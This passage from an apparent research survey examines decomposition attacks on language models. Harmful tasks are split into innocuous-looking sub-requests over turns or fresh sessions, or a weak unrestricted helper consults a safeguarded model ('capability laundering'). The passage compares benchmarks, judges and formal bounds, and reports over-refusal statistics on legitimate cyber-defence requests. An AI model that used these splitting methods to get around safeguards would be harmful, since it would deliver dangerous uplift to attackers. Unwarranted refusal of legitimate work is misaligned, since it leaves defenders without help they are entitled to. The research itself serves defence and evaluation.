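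The method did worse on 149 successful conversations from the escalation attack Crescendo. With Llama, the AUROC was 0.502 for separate messages, which is about chance, and 0.316 for the whole history, where the attacks usually looked less harmful than ordinary conversations. Neither model had gone through fine-tuning like MOCHA's, so these results only describe models before such training. The method also measures only one internal signal, and a model may represent a user's purpose in ways that the method does not detect.

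### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing only whether the set of sub-requests is complete. In the school's case, the complete conversation would contain the battery, motor and sensor questions, and the incomplete one would replace one of them with a robotics question that contributes nothing to a contest entry, such as how to clean the wheels. No message would mention the contest or ask the chatbot to assemble anything. The researchers would first check that the chatbot answers each question on its own in a new session.

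The questions appear in shuffled order, but the last is always one of the three necessary ones. The model therefore gets the same final message after two different histories. For example, the sensor question may follow the battery and motor questions, or the battery question and the one about cleaning wheels. Each necessary question comes last equally often, so no single question can serve as the signal to refuse.

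A refusal counts only if it comes at the final question. Refusing a later request for a summary is too late, because the chatbot has already supplied the last missing answer. The researchers count earlier refusals separately, since no set is complete at that point.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a team trains one model in different ways and tests each version on 200 complete and 200 incomplete conversations.

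| Training (invented example) | Complete sets refused | Incomplete sets refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Harmful single messages | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Harmful conversations | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Harmful conversations and harmless incomplete ones | 55% | 10% | 45 points |

The version trained only on harmful conversations would score best on a test that used only complete sets, because it refuses 60% of them. But it refuses almost as many incomplete sets, so it has mostly learned to refuse long technical conversations. The gap between the two rates is 5 points, with a 95% range of about −5 to 15, which includes zero. The version also trained on harmless incomplete conversations refuses slightly fewer complete sets, but its gap is 45 points, with a range of about 37 to 53. Complete and incomplete sets end with the same messages,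 so that gap must come from the earlier turns.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses a similar control for the opposite problem, in which harmless users ask a first question that looks harmful. It compares conversations in which the user explains a benign purpose with ones in which the user keeps talking without explaining. It also tests the opening question on its own and in a single message with the full explanation. These comparisons separate the effect of knowing the user's purpose from the effect of a longer conversation.

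The complete and incomplete conversations must not differ in any accidental way. Sun and colleagues found such a difference in their own data, where every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters and none of the original sub-requests did. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.9999, but its AUROC fell to 0.489, no better than guessing, after the team deleted the shared text. In the deciding experiment, a classifier that reads only one message at a time should also be unable to distinguish complete from incomplete conversations.

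The harmless conversations should also resemble what people really write. With a window of three user messages, Sheta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.98 when a language model had generated the harmless conversations, but only 0.76 when they were real. The threshold that worked best on the generated conversations wrongly flagged 91% of the real ones. A fine-tuned model could likewise appear selective when tested on generated conversations and still refuse many ordinary users.

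If a model refused complete and incomplete sets equally often, the researchers would still need to know whether it had failed to infer the purpose or had inferred it and answered anyway. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that process both images and text, checks this by giving the model a true and a false statement about the user's goal to judge from the conversation. Its harmful conversations would not suit this experiment, because they either begin or end with an openly harmful turn. But the same check, applied to the robot questions, could identify a chatbot that infers that the pupil is designing a contest entry but has not learned to act on it. Refusal training could build on that inference, whereas a chatbot that could only guess at the purpose would first have to learn to infer it from the questions as a group.

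## Benchmarks that compare one turn, many turns and separate sessions

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the conversation history by removing it. The school could send its chatbot the battery, motor and sensor questions in one message, then over three turns of one session, and then in three new sessions. The last two tests differ only in the conversation history, so if the chatbot declines more often in the three-turn session, the earlier turns must be the reason.

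That last step isolates what conversational training can contribute, because a model can't use a learned ability to combine turns when each question arrives in a new session. Any refusals that remain are responses to each question on its own.

To tell whether training taught a chatbot to use earlier turns, researchers would have to test it before and after that training, with the questions asked both in one session and across separate sessions. Suppose, hypothetically, that before training pupils get a complete contest entry in 60% of attempts either way. If training lowers the rate to 20% in one session but leaves it at 60% across separate sessions, the chatbot has learned to use the earlier turns. If both rates fall to 20%, it has only become more likely to refuse each question, and it will probably refuse more homework questions too. The existing comparisons test models as their developers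 released them, so they measure how much the history helps those models but can't identify which part of the training is responsible.

### Three deliveries of the same task

In *Magnet*, Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on two harmful tasks, delivered in one turn, over many turns or in separate sessions. They divided a task involving a phishing kit (material for stealing passwords) into five steps and one involving an incendiary weapon into three. They ran each combination of model, task and delivery 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. In the separate sessions, a fresh agent handled each step and received only the earlier output that the step required.

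GPT-4.1 scored the combined results against a checklist, and a run succeeded if it met at least half of the items. The average success rate was 18.7% with everything in one message, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% across separate sessions. The paper reports that the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. However, treating the 360 runs for each delivery method as independent gives a slight overlap between the first two intervals (about 15–23% and 22–31%), but none between the second and third. The evidence is therefore stronger for the increase from several turns to separate sessions, which removes the conversation history, although it comes from only two tasks.

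Isak and Dressman also had a language model sort the failures into refusals and lost context, as when a later agent lacked something an earlier one had failed to produce. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures at each step from one message to separate sessions. Failures also became less common, so the extra successes came at least partly from fewer refusals.

The averages hide large differences between models. Splitting the request did not meaningfully raise the success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Success rates can be similar across deliveries whether a model is well or poorly defended. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the main component of the phishing task in 46.7% of its runs across the three deliveries, so it was not well defended. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced that component and met none of the checklist items for the weapon, so it cannot have succeeded under any delivery.

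Two design details make the 11-point gain from separate sessions harder to interpret. Each fresh agent worked with a simulated attacker that kept the conversation going until the step was complete, and the paper does not report whether the other delivery methods allowed as many attempts. The steps also came with innocent cover stories, and one included a feature meant to avoid a refusal. Some steps might therefore fail Sun and colleagues' requirement that every piece pass a filter by itself.

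### Coding agents with and without a shared conversation

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) makes a similar comparison with coding agents. An attacker writes three routine-looking work orders (tickets) that together introduce a security flaw into a program. The agent never learns of the harmful aim. For each of the 199 sets of tickets, the researchers checked that the flaw was absent after the first two tickets and present after the third. They judged each agent's work by running an attack on the finished software rather than relying on a language model's opinion.

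When each ticket went to a new session, the nine agents produced exploitable software in 53.3% to 85.9% of cases and refused only twice. Steinberg and Gal repeated the test with all three tickets in one session, and also gave four of the models the whole change as a single direct request. The last column below shows how much of the difference between separate sessions and the direct request disappeared when the tickets shared a session.

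| Model | Flaw produced, direct request | Flaw produced, separate sessions | Fall with a shared session | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 85.9% | 22.6 points | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 61.8% | 2.0 points | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 58.8% | 15.4 points | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 53.3% | 10.4 points | 20% |

The paper's summary gives this share as about half, which does not match the individual results. The Gemini and Kimi agents barely changed. Most of these models evidently made little use of the earlier tickets even when they had them. A small difference between one session and several therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that fails to combine turns will do badly in both.

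Clearing the conversation left the code from the first two tickets in the project, where an agent in a new session could inspect it. A chatbot that answers the sensor question in a new session has no comparable record of the earlier work.

### One message against several turns

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks succeed more often over several turns than in a single message. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the MT-AgentRisk benchmark by converting 365 harmful single-turn tasks for agents into conversations of about three turns. Attack success rates rose for all six models, with increases ranging from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only 30.4% of the conversions split the task into parts. The others disguised it, for instance by giving a harmful command a harmless name.

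A further test on 70 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed unrelated errands between the original turns, which also raised the success rate. The model still had the whole history, so the distance between the relevant turns alone may have weakened its response.

Other comparisons found that extra turns can help or hinder an attack. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), the same attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% over several turns. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns, compared with none of those on GPT-3.5. *M2S* (2025) found that many models became more vulnerable when researchers condensed a multi-turn attack into one prompt. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 closed models. Under multi-turn attack, the success rate was more than 54 points higher for two models and lower for all three Amazon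 Nova models, but the single-turn and multi-turn tasks were not matched.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method may succeed more often because it writes better prompts or makes more attempts. Comparing complete attack methods cannot separate these advantages from the effect of using several turns, so studies that keep the sub-requests fixed are more informative.

### DecompBench

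Many of the tasks in these benchmarks were not designed to be split, and some of the pieces still look suspicious. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried to avoid this problem with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that use databases, file storage and other office software. They first wrote 101 templates in which several steps depend on one another and no single step completes the task. GPT-4o turned detailed versions of these templates into written tasks and then, in a separate process, split each task into three to nine sub-requests, averaging six.

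To check that the pieces looked harmless alone, the researchers gave all 1,522 of them, without the overall task or the neighbouring pieces, to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe requests. On average, the guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the pieces benign. One person checked a random sample of 150 and agreed with the guards on 94.7% to 98.7% of them.

In one run, each agent received the whole task in a single prompt. In a separate run, it received the sub-requests one at a time, with the conversation cleared after each but files and database changes kept. If the agent refused any sub-request, the whole task counted as refused. A task counted as a success only if the final result passed every check.

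| Model | Whole task refused | Split task refused | Whole task completed | Split task completed | Split task neither refused nor completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
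| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 41.5% |

Refusals fell sharply for every model, even though the split version gave each model several chances to refuse. The tasks also required a capable model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none.

These results cannot show how much the missing history mattered, because the whole task states the harmful aim openly, while the split version both hides the aim and clears the history. DecompBench has no condition in which the same pieces arrive over several turns of one session. The school would have the same problem if it compared an open request for a contest entry with three questions asked in three sessions.

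The remaining refusals could have occurred without any model inferring the larger aim. With the history gone, an agent could react only to the current piece or to what earlier pieces had left in its files. If about 3% of pieces look suspicious and these are spread at random, roughly one in six tasks with six pieces will contain at least one. That alone could account for refusal rates of up to 16.6%.

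Liao and colleagues obtained a similar result with questions to chatbots. They split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and asked eight models every question in isolation. The models answered 89.7% of the questions without refusing, partly refused 7.2% and fully refused 3.2%. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% but partly refused 19.2%, so counting only full refusals would miss most of its refusals.

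### Synthetic splits and automatic judges

It is unclear how closely these splits resemble those real attackers use. In DecompBench, GPT-4o divided each task in advance, adding neutral steps and sometimes concealing information in files. Real attackers can change their next request after a refusal and may organise the work differently. For example, Infosecurity Magazine describes a hacking toolkit that assigns separate roles to more than a dozen agents. Liao and colleagues note that measuring how common such attacks are would require private usage logs, which they did not have.

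Steinberg and Gal's success rates also depend on selection. They kept about half of roughly 400 candidate sets of tickets, discarding those with unnatural divisions or unreliable exploits, so the rates would probably be lower for a random set of tickets. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute took another approach to realism in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, working with law enforcement and policy experts to design three multi-turn scenarios.

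Automatic judges are more reliable when they check a concrete result. In DecompBench, fixed rules alone decide 74.9% of the checks, for example by looking for a changed database entry. GPT-4o helps decide the rest, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 91.3% of a sample of 150. In MT-AgentRisk, GPT-4.1 agreed with human evaluations 93.5% of the time. A manual repeat of 100 successes reported by Steinberg and Gal's exploit tests confirmed all of them.

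A judge using Magnet's checklist can award points for a product that was never made. Two of the eight phishing items give a point if the finished product lacks a certain marker. GPT-5.6 Sol received each of these points in 21.7% of its runs, although it never made either product. An attempt needs four points to count as a success, so these two are not enough on their own, but they bring a partly completed attempt closer to that threshold. Usefulness is even harder to judge, and Liao and colleagues found low agreement between some pairs of their language-model judges.

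### Failures that look like safety

Splitting a task too finely can also make it fail. In one DecompBench run, an agent misread a reply from an earlier step, and every later step used the wrong value. The attack failed without any safeguard stopping it. Across the seven models, 68% to 97% of the failures on split tasks involved no refusal.

Such failures can make one model look safer than another. Claude Opus 5's completion rate on split tasks was 25 percentage points lower than that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but its refusal rate was only 8 points higher. The other 17 points came from tasks it attempted but did not finish. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attribute the larger models' weaker results to overthinking.

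*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that performance on harmless tasks also fell over several turns, by an average of 30–40%. A low success rate over many turns may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with long conversations. Starting a new session can remove both that difficulty and the evidence of harmful intent, and either change could raise the success rate.

The opposite mistake is to classify a deliberate safeguard as incompetence. Magnet's grader counted every failure without a clear refusal as lost context. But in Steinberg and Gal's direct-request test, OpenAI's coding agents often wrote a secure version of the requested feature without refusing. Hangyu Mei reports a subtler case in a test of three Claude models on four tasks. The most capable model sometimes answered with trivial example topics that made the pieces harder to assemble. Its average harm score across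 sessions was 1.47, slightly lower than the other models' 1.63 and 1.64.

Testing a harmless task with the same structure would help to distinguish safe behaviour from inability. The school could split an approved robot project into the same number of questions and count how often the answers produce a working design. If only half of these attempts succeed, a 50% failure rate among cheating pupils is no evidence that the chatbot recognised the cheating.

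## Experiments in which the answers are combined outside the model

An attacker can also leave the planning and the assembly to a second model. Suppose the pupil has a small chatbot at home that never refuses but can't design a working robot alone. It identifies the facts it lacks, asks the school's better chatbot about each one in a new session, and builds the design from the replies. Researchers have tested this arrangement with a weaker model that has no safeguards (the helper) and a stronger model that has them.

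Refusal training can do little in this case, because the school would want a physics pupil to get every one of these replies. Only the finished contest entry breaks a rule, and it appears on a computer that the school does not control.

The damage in such a case is the uplift, meaning how much better the home chatbot does with the replies than without them. A finished design is not enough to prove uplift. An experiment also has to rule out the possibility that the home chatbot could have managed alone, or that it improved only because the pupil gave it better software.

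### Combinations against single models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an early test using 300 tasks that each call for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 models nearly always refused, while open models such as Meta's Llama 2 usually lacked the skill. When Claude 3 Opus did the difficult, harmless part of each task and Llama 2 70B did the easy, harmful part, they succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model got much above 3% alone, even when the task was split and one model did both parts, so splitting the task was not enough without the second model.

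Other pairs gained much less. With Opus's help, the open model Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B went from zero to 4%. In a second experiment, on 130 hacking tasks, the weaker model split each task itself, and Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% to 22%.

These numbers depend on GPT-4, which judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to check the code without a language model's help. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the tasks. A more basic problem is that an attacker has no reason to split a task that the stronger model will do when asked. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks.

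Brown and colleagues therefore built a test from multiple-choice questions that several strong models without strict safeguards answer the same way, that a safety-trained Claude model refuses, and that weak models get wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidate questions met all three conditions, leaving 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. The test treats the strong models' shared answer as correct, so some of its answers may be wrong.

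The helper was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the team had also fine-tuned on harmless questions to make it better at splitting. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly for five of the seven stronger models. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
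| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the clearest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5's answers added roughly 17 to 23 points to the helper's score, which was about 28% to 33% when the helper split the questions, answered the pieces and assembled the result without a stronger model. The 49-point difference between GPT-5's first and last columns overstates the uplift, because guessing among four options already gets 25% right.

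Many of the sub-requests were also less innocent than a clean decomposition requires. In the version of the attack without the fine-tuned splitter, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. Both models' safeguards therefore still blocked many sub-requests, and a more careful split might have succeeded more often.

Brown and colleagues also tested how much a defender could gain by training on single requests. They fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of the sub-requests, and its AUROC on the rest rose from 0.60 to 0.76. The same training raised it from 0.71 to 0.89 for jailbreak prompts, so the sub-requests contained some signal, though less than jailbreaks did. The result probably overstates how well the classifier would perform in deployment. The harmless examples were sub-requests from another question set, not requests from ordinary users, so the classifier may have learned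 to tell the two sets apart.

The gains were smaller on cybersecurity than on biology, partly because the models refused fewer of the cybersecurity questions to begin with. With 15 questions, a single answer moves the score by almost 7 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

On WMDP, a set of hazardous-knowledge questions that models rarely refuse, splitting the questions gave worse results than asking the stronger model directly. Splitting is therefore useful only when the stronger model would refuse the direct request.

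### How much the helper matters

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft, September 2026) reports the most careful test of uplift so far. The helper keeps the whole task, works on it step by step, and may consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 when it gets stuck. Every consultation starts a new session. Russinovich and colleagues call this technique capability laundering.

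A cybersecurity task counts in this study only if it passes three checks before any consultation takes place:

- The stronger model solves the task in at least one of up to three attempts.
- The same model refuses the task once the researchers add a stricter safety policy to its instructions.
- The helper fails all its attempts, even with the same supporting software that it will have later.

The third check separates the effect of the answers from the effect of better software. For the tasks that pass the checks, the researchers then switch on consultation, give the helper up to three more attempts, and count how many it solves. They use 43 tasks from CyBench, a collection of hacking-contest puzzles, and 43 from BountyBench, which uses known flaws in real software. Each cell below gives the number of tasks solved with help out of the number that passed the checks.

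| Helper | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

In total, consultation turned 43 of 122 failures on the puzzles into successes, but only 9 of 83 on real software. Gemma-4-31B did much better than the other models. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Muse-Glimmer-30B is almost as large and solved nothing on BountyBench. Skill at working alone doesn't explain it either, because Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks without help.

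Gemma-4-31B solved one BountyBench task after three consultations, each about the obstacle it had just met. On the same task, Muse-Glimmer made 18, 21 and 27 consultations in its three attempts with Opus and failed every time. It kept asking Opus to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open, and it asked again for facts it already had.

The study's design makes the recovery rates look stronger than they are. It counted tasks that the helper had failed three times, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. A helper with a one-in-five chance at each attempt fails three times in a row about half the time, and would then solve the task within three more attempts about half the time without any help. The study doesn't report how often the helper succeeded when given three more attempts without help. Muse-Glimmer's 0 of 35 suggests that it seldom succeeded by luck on BountyBench, but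 a helper that often comes close would benefit more from extra attempts.

The other weakness is that the refusals came from the added policy. GPT-5.5 and Opus solved these tasks with their providers' own safeguards in place, so a real attacker could have asked them directly. Russinovich and colleagues consider the added policy conservative because the stronger model also had to follow it during every consultation. That is fair, but for cybersecurity they have shown that splitting gets around a policy stricter than the ones these providers were using.

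The policy required the model to assess its assistance over the whole conversation rather than one message at a time, but each session contained only one question, so the model had no earlier assistance to assess.

A helper that already does well alone can also gain little from another model's answers. When Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with larger open models, Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's answers, although Gemini 2.5's answers raised its score to 85%. Llama-3.1-405B went from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's answers, but it had refused some of the original questions, so part of that gain may not come from new knowledge. Together with the results for Muse-Glimmer, this suggests that uplift is largest for a helper that lacks the knowledge but is skilled enough to use it.

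An attacker may not need to consult the stronger model during the task. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers. This closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry.

### How much the answering model matters

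Liao and colleagues tested 600 harmful aims, keeping the same helper model throughout and changing only the model that answered its questions. The helper, an open model with 14 billion weights and its refusals removed, wrote five questions for each aim and later combined the answers. Four language models then compared the results in pairs and chose the one that would be more useful in practice.

In the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, the judges usually preferred results built on the larger models' answers to those built on the smallest model's. Larger models therefore seem to give an attacker better material, at least within a family. The paper gives a possible mathematical explanation.

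The account starts from an ideal that training aims at. For each question, the training data implies a range of possible answers, each with some probability, and a model with unlimited data and capacity would reproduce those probabilities exactly. This is the reference answer distribution. Let Δ be the average divergence of a real model's answers from it, which equals the model's excess loss. Let R be the probability that k answers from the real model, once assembled, give a forbidden result, and let R\* be the same probability for answers drawn from the reference distribution. Then

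|R − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

The proof takes three steps. The answers come from separate sessions, so their divergences add up to kΔ. Assembly cannot increase this total, because the helper's method is the same in both cases and only the answers differ. Finally, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, if two distributions have divergence D, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2).

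With k = 5 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is √0.025, or about 0.16. If answers from the reference distribution produce the forbidden result 40% of the time, the real model's answers would produce it between about 24% and 56% of the time.

The bound doesn't imply that risk rises with size. The risk of a larger model with a smaller Δ must come closer to R\*, but it may approach from above or below. If the training data lacks the necessary ingredients, R\* may be close to zero, and a better model's risk must then be close to zero too.

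A small excess loss per token can still produce a large Δ, because Δ applies to whole answers. An excess loss of 0.01 per token gives Δ = 1 over an answer of 100 tokens. The bound for five questions is then about 1.6, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Refusal training could still be useful despite the bound. When a model declines a sub-request, it departs from the reference distribution by design, which increases Δ and allows R to fall well below R\*. It also leads to more false blocks.

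Liao and colleagues tested the underlying idea on harmless material. They broke 100 how-to instructions into separate facts, scattered the facts through a training text, and left out the instructions themselves. They then trained small three-layer models of different widths. According to the paper's appendix, the comparison models were trained on facts from other instructions. The wider models assigned higher probability to the missing instructions, and the advantage of having the right facts grew with width. This supports the claim that larger models are better at recovering a whole from scattered parts, but these models are far smaller than any chatbot.

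### Partial refusals

The next table gives the refusal rates of all eight answering models over 3,000 questions each. The last column gives a separate score for the assembled result, averaged over four judges, from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a fully specific and convincing answer).

| Answering model | Fully refused | Partly refused | Not refused | Score after assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% | 0.85 |
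| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 94.8% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% | 0.96 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 94.6% | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 85.6% | 0.95 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% | 0.98 |

GPT-5.2 withheld something more often than any other model, yet its answers led to the highest score. In one published example, it declined to help with the harmful aim but listed what matters in the legitimate version of the same activity. The school's chatbot would do something similar if it refused to design a contest entry but explained how hobbyists choose a motor. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright far more often, which left the helper with less to combine, and its results did relatively poorly in the paired comparisons.

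Liao and colleagues conclude that partial refusals can still supply usable fragments. Their example makes this plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure how much those fragments contribute. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the questions in full, and those answers alone might explain its score. Deleting the partly refused answers before assembly would show how much they add. This test would be worth running because some defences, such as Miah and colleagues' TRACE, train models to give partial refusals.

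The scores are weak evidence of expertise. Every judge gave the maximum score to more than two-thirds of the results, and even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, reached 0.85. The study also didn't test the helper without any answers, so it compares answering models with one another and doesn't measure uplift in the strict sense.

The paired comparisons can show more differences, but the judges often disagreed. When the judges compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four chose the same winner for 81% of the aims, but all four did so for only 21%. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.066 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

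### Rubric scores and real uplift

The biology part of the capability laundering study also depends on a language model's judgement. An expert on biological risk defined eight steps in a hypothetical attack and wrote a 100-point rubric for each. Russinovich and colleagues collected 25 responses per step under each condition, and Grok-4.3 scored them.

Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 when it answered alone, 75.3 with the supporting software, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. So the software accounted for 13 of the roughly 21 points gained, and GPT-5.5's answers added about 8. The software also gave the helper information about the rubric, which may have led it to write what the judge would reward.

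Grok-4.3 was also one of the two models the helper could consult. But favouritism is unlikely to explain the gain, because the average was the same whether the helper consulted GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3.

The gains were larger on steps that resembled ordinary science. Consultation added about 12 to 15 points on two steps that draw on general laboratory knowledge and nothing on one that concerns releasing a weapon. OpenAI's filters tended to block more questions on the steps with smaller gains. Safeguards on single requests therefore still helped when a question's purpose was clear.

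Eight points on such a scale are hard to interpret. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested an older kind of chemistry rubric, which counts technical terms that strong models tend to use. When they planted mistakes in good answers, the rubric lowered the score for only 10.5% of them, although one wrong solvent can ruin a procedure. When comparing two answers, the rubric agreed with human experts on which was better 75% of the time, and choosing the longer answer agreed with them 72% of the time.

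It even ranked expert-checked, published procedures for harmless chemicals far below a language model's attempts. A method that compared each step with a reference answer matched the experts' judgments 88% of the time but still missed about half of the planted mistakes. The biology rubrics may be better, since an expert wrote them to measure practical usefulness, but the study reports no test of them with planted mistakes.

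The cybersecurity results are more reliable because a fluent but wrong answer gets no credit on either benchmark. In CyBench the helper must submit the exact hidden text, and in BountyBench its attack must work on the flawed software and fail once the flaw is repaired.

All of these experiments measure gains for a helper model rather than for a person. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in, imperfectly, for someone without expertise. But a person who can search the web may gain less from the stronger model than the helper did, and a better written plan may be of little use to someone who lacks the laboratory skill to follow it.

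## Formal results on what can be known from a single request

Some mathematical results describe how much any training or filter can achieve when the model has only the current question as input. These results depend on assumptions that hold for some sub-requests but not others.

### The same question with two labels

Suppose a training set contains the sensor question many times, word for word. A share s of the copies have the label "refuse", because a cheating pupil sent them, and the rest have the label "answer". The text of the question is the same in every copy. If the model refuses with probability p, its average loss on this question, and the p that minimises it, are

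L(p) = −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

dL/dp = −s/p + (1 − s)/(1 − p) = 0, so p = s

The model with the lowest loss refuses at the labelled rate, as in the earlier example with one refusal among 1,000 copies. Liao and colleagues use the same property to define their reference answer distribution. More data and a larger model can bring p closer to s, but they can't make p differ between the cheat and the physics pupil.

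Other methods change the refusal rate without distinguishing between the two askers. If the service always picks the model's more probable reply, everyone gets an answer when s is below one half and a refusal when it is above. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the same reply for everyone, whichever earns more reward on average.

The calculation applies only when the whole input is identical. Within one session the input includes the earlier turns, so the labels conflict only if honest users, such as a pupil building a robot for fun, have the same conversation.

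### One attacker among 10,000 people

Suppose that 10,000 people ask the same question and one of them is an attacker. A model that refuses each request with probability p stops the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses 9,999p of the other people on average.

| Refusal rate | Chance of refusing the attacker | Expected false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
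| 50% | 50% | 5,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 9,999 |

Doubling the protection also doubles the number of false blocks. Training on accurate labels would produce the result in the top row, where the attacker almost always gets an answer.

A filter can do better only if the attacker's request differs from the others. Suppose the attacker's wording is slightly unusual, and a filter catches such wording 90% of the time while wrongly blocking 1% of ordinary users. If there are 10,000 ordinary users for each attacker, even this good filter blocks about 100 of them for a 90% chance of blocking the attacker. If the attacker copies the question from a homework sheet, the filter loses even this advantage.

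Real models already refuse many legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate, and found that models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The models were evidently reacting to words that defenders need and attackers can often avoid.

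An attacker who needs several answers is somewhat easier to stop. Suppose a task needs four answers, and 10,000 ordinary people ask each of the four questions. Refusing each question 10% of the time stops the attacker 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴) and causes about 4,000 false blocks. Refusing just one of the questions 34% of the time gives the same protection and causes about 3,400. Concentrating refusals on one necessary question, preferably the one that the fewest ordinary people ask, therefore causes the fewest false blocks for the same protection.

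### Limiting what the answers reveal

A provider could also try to limit how much an attacker learns, regardless of the questions asked. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of decomposed requests and argued that providers should treat them as a security problem, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, developed a formal theory of the problem that distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to become more confident of a forbidden answer, and may do so without the model producing a forbidden output. If the attacker assigns probability *a* to the correct answer before the attack and *b* after it, the leakage is *b* log(*b*/*a*).

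For example, the home chatbot may have to choose the right motor for a contest entry from a list. If the school's answers raise the home chatbot's confidence in the right motor from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 2 using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02, because the home chatbot would still almost certainly choose the wrong motor.

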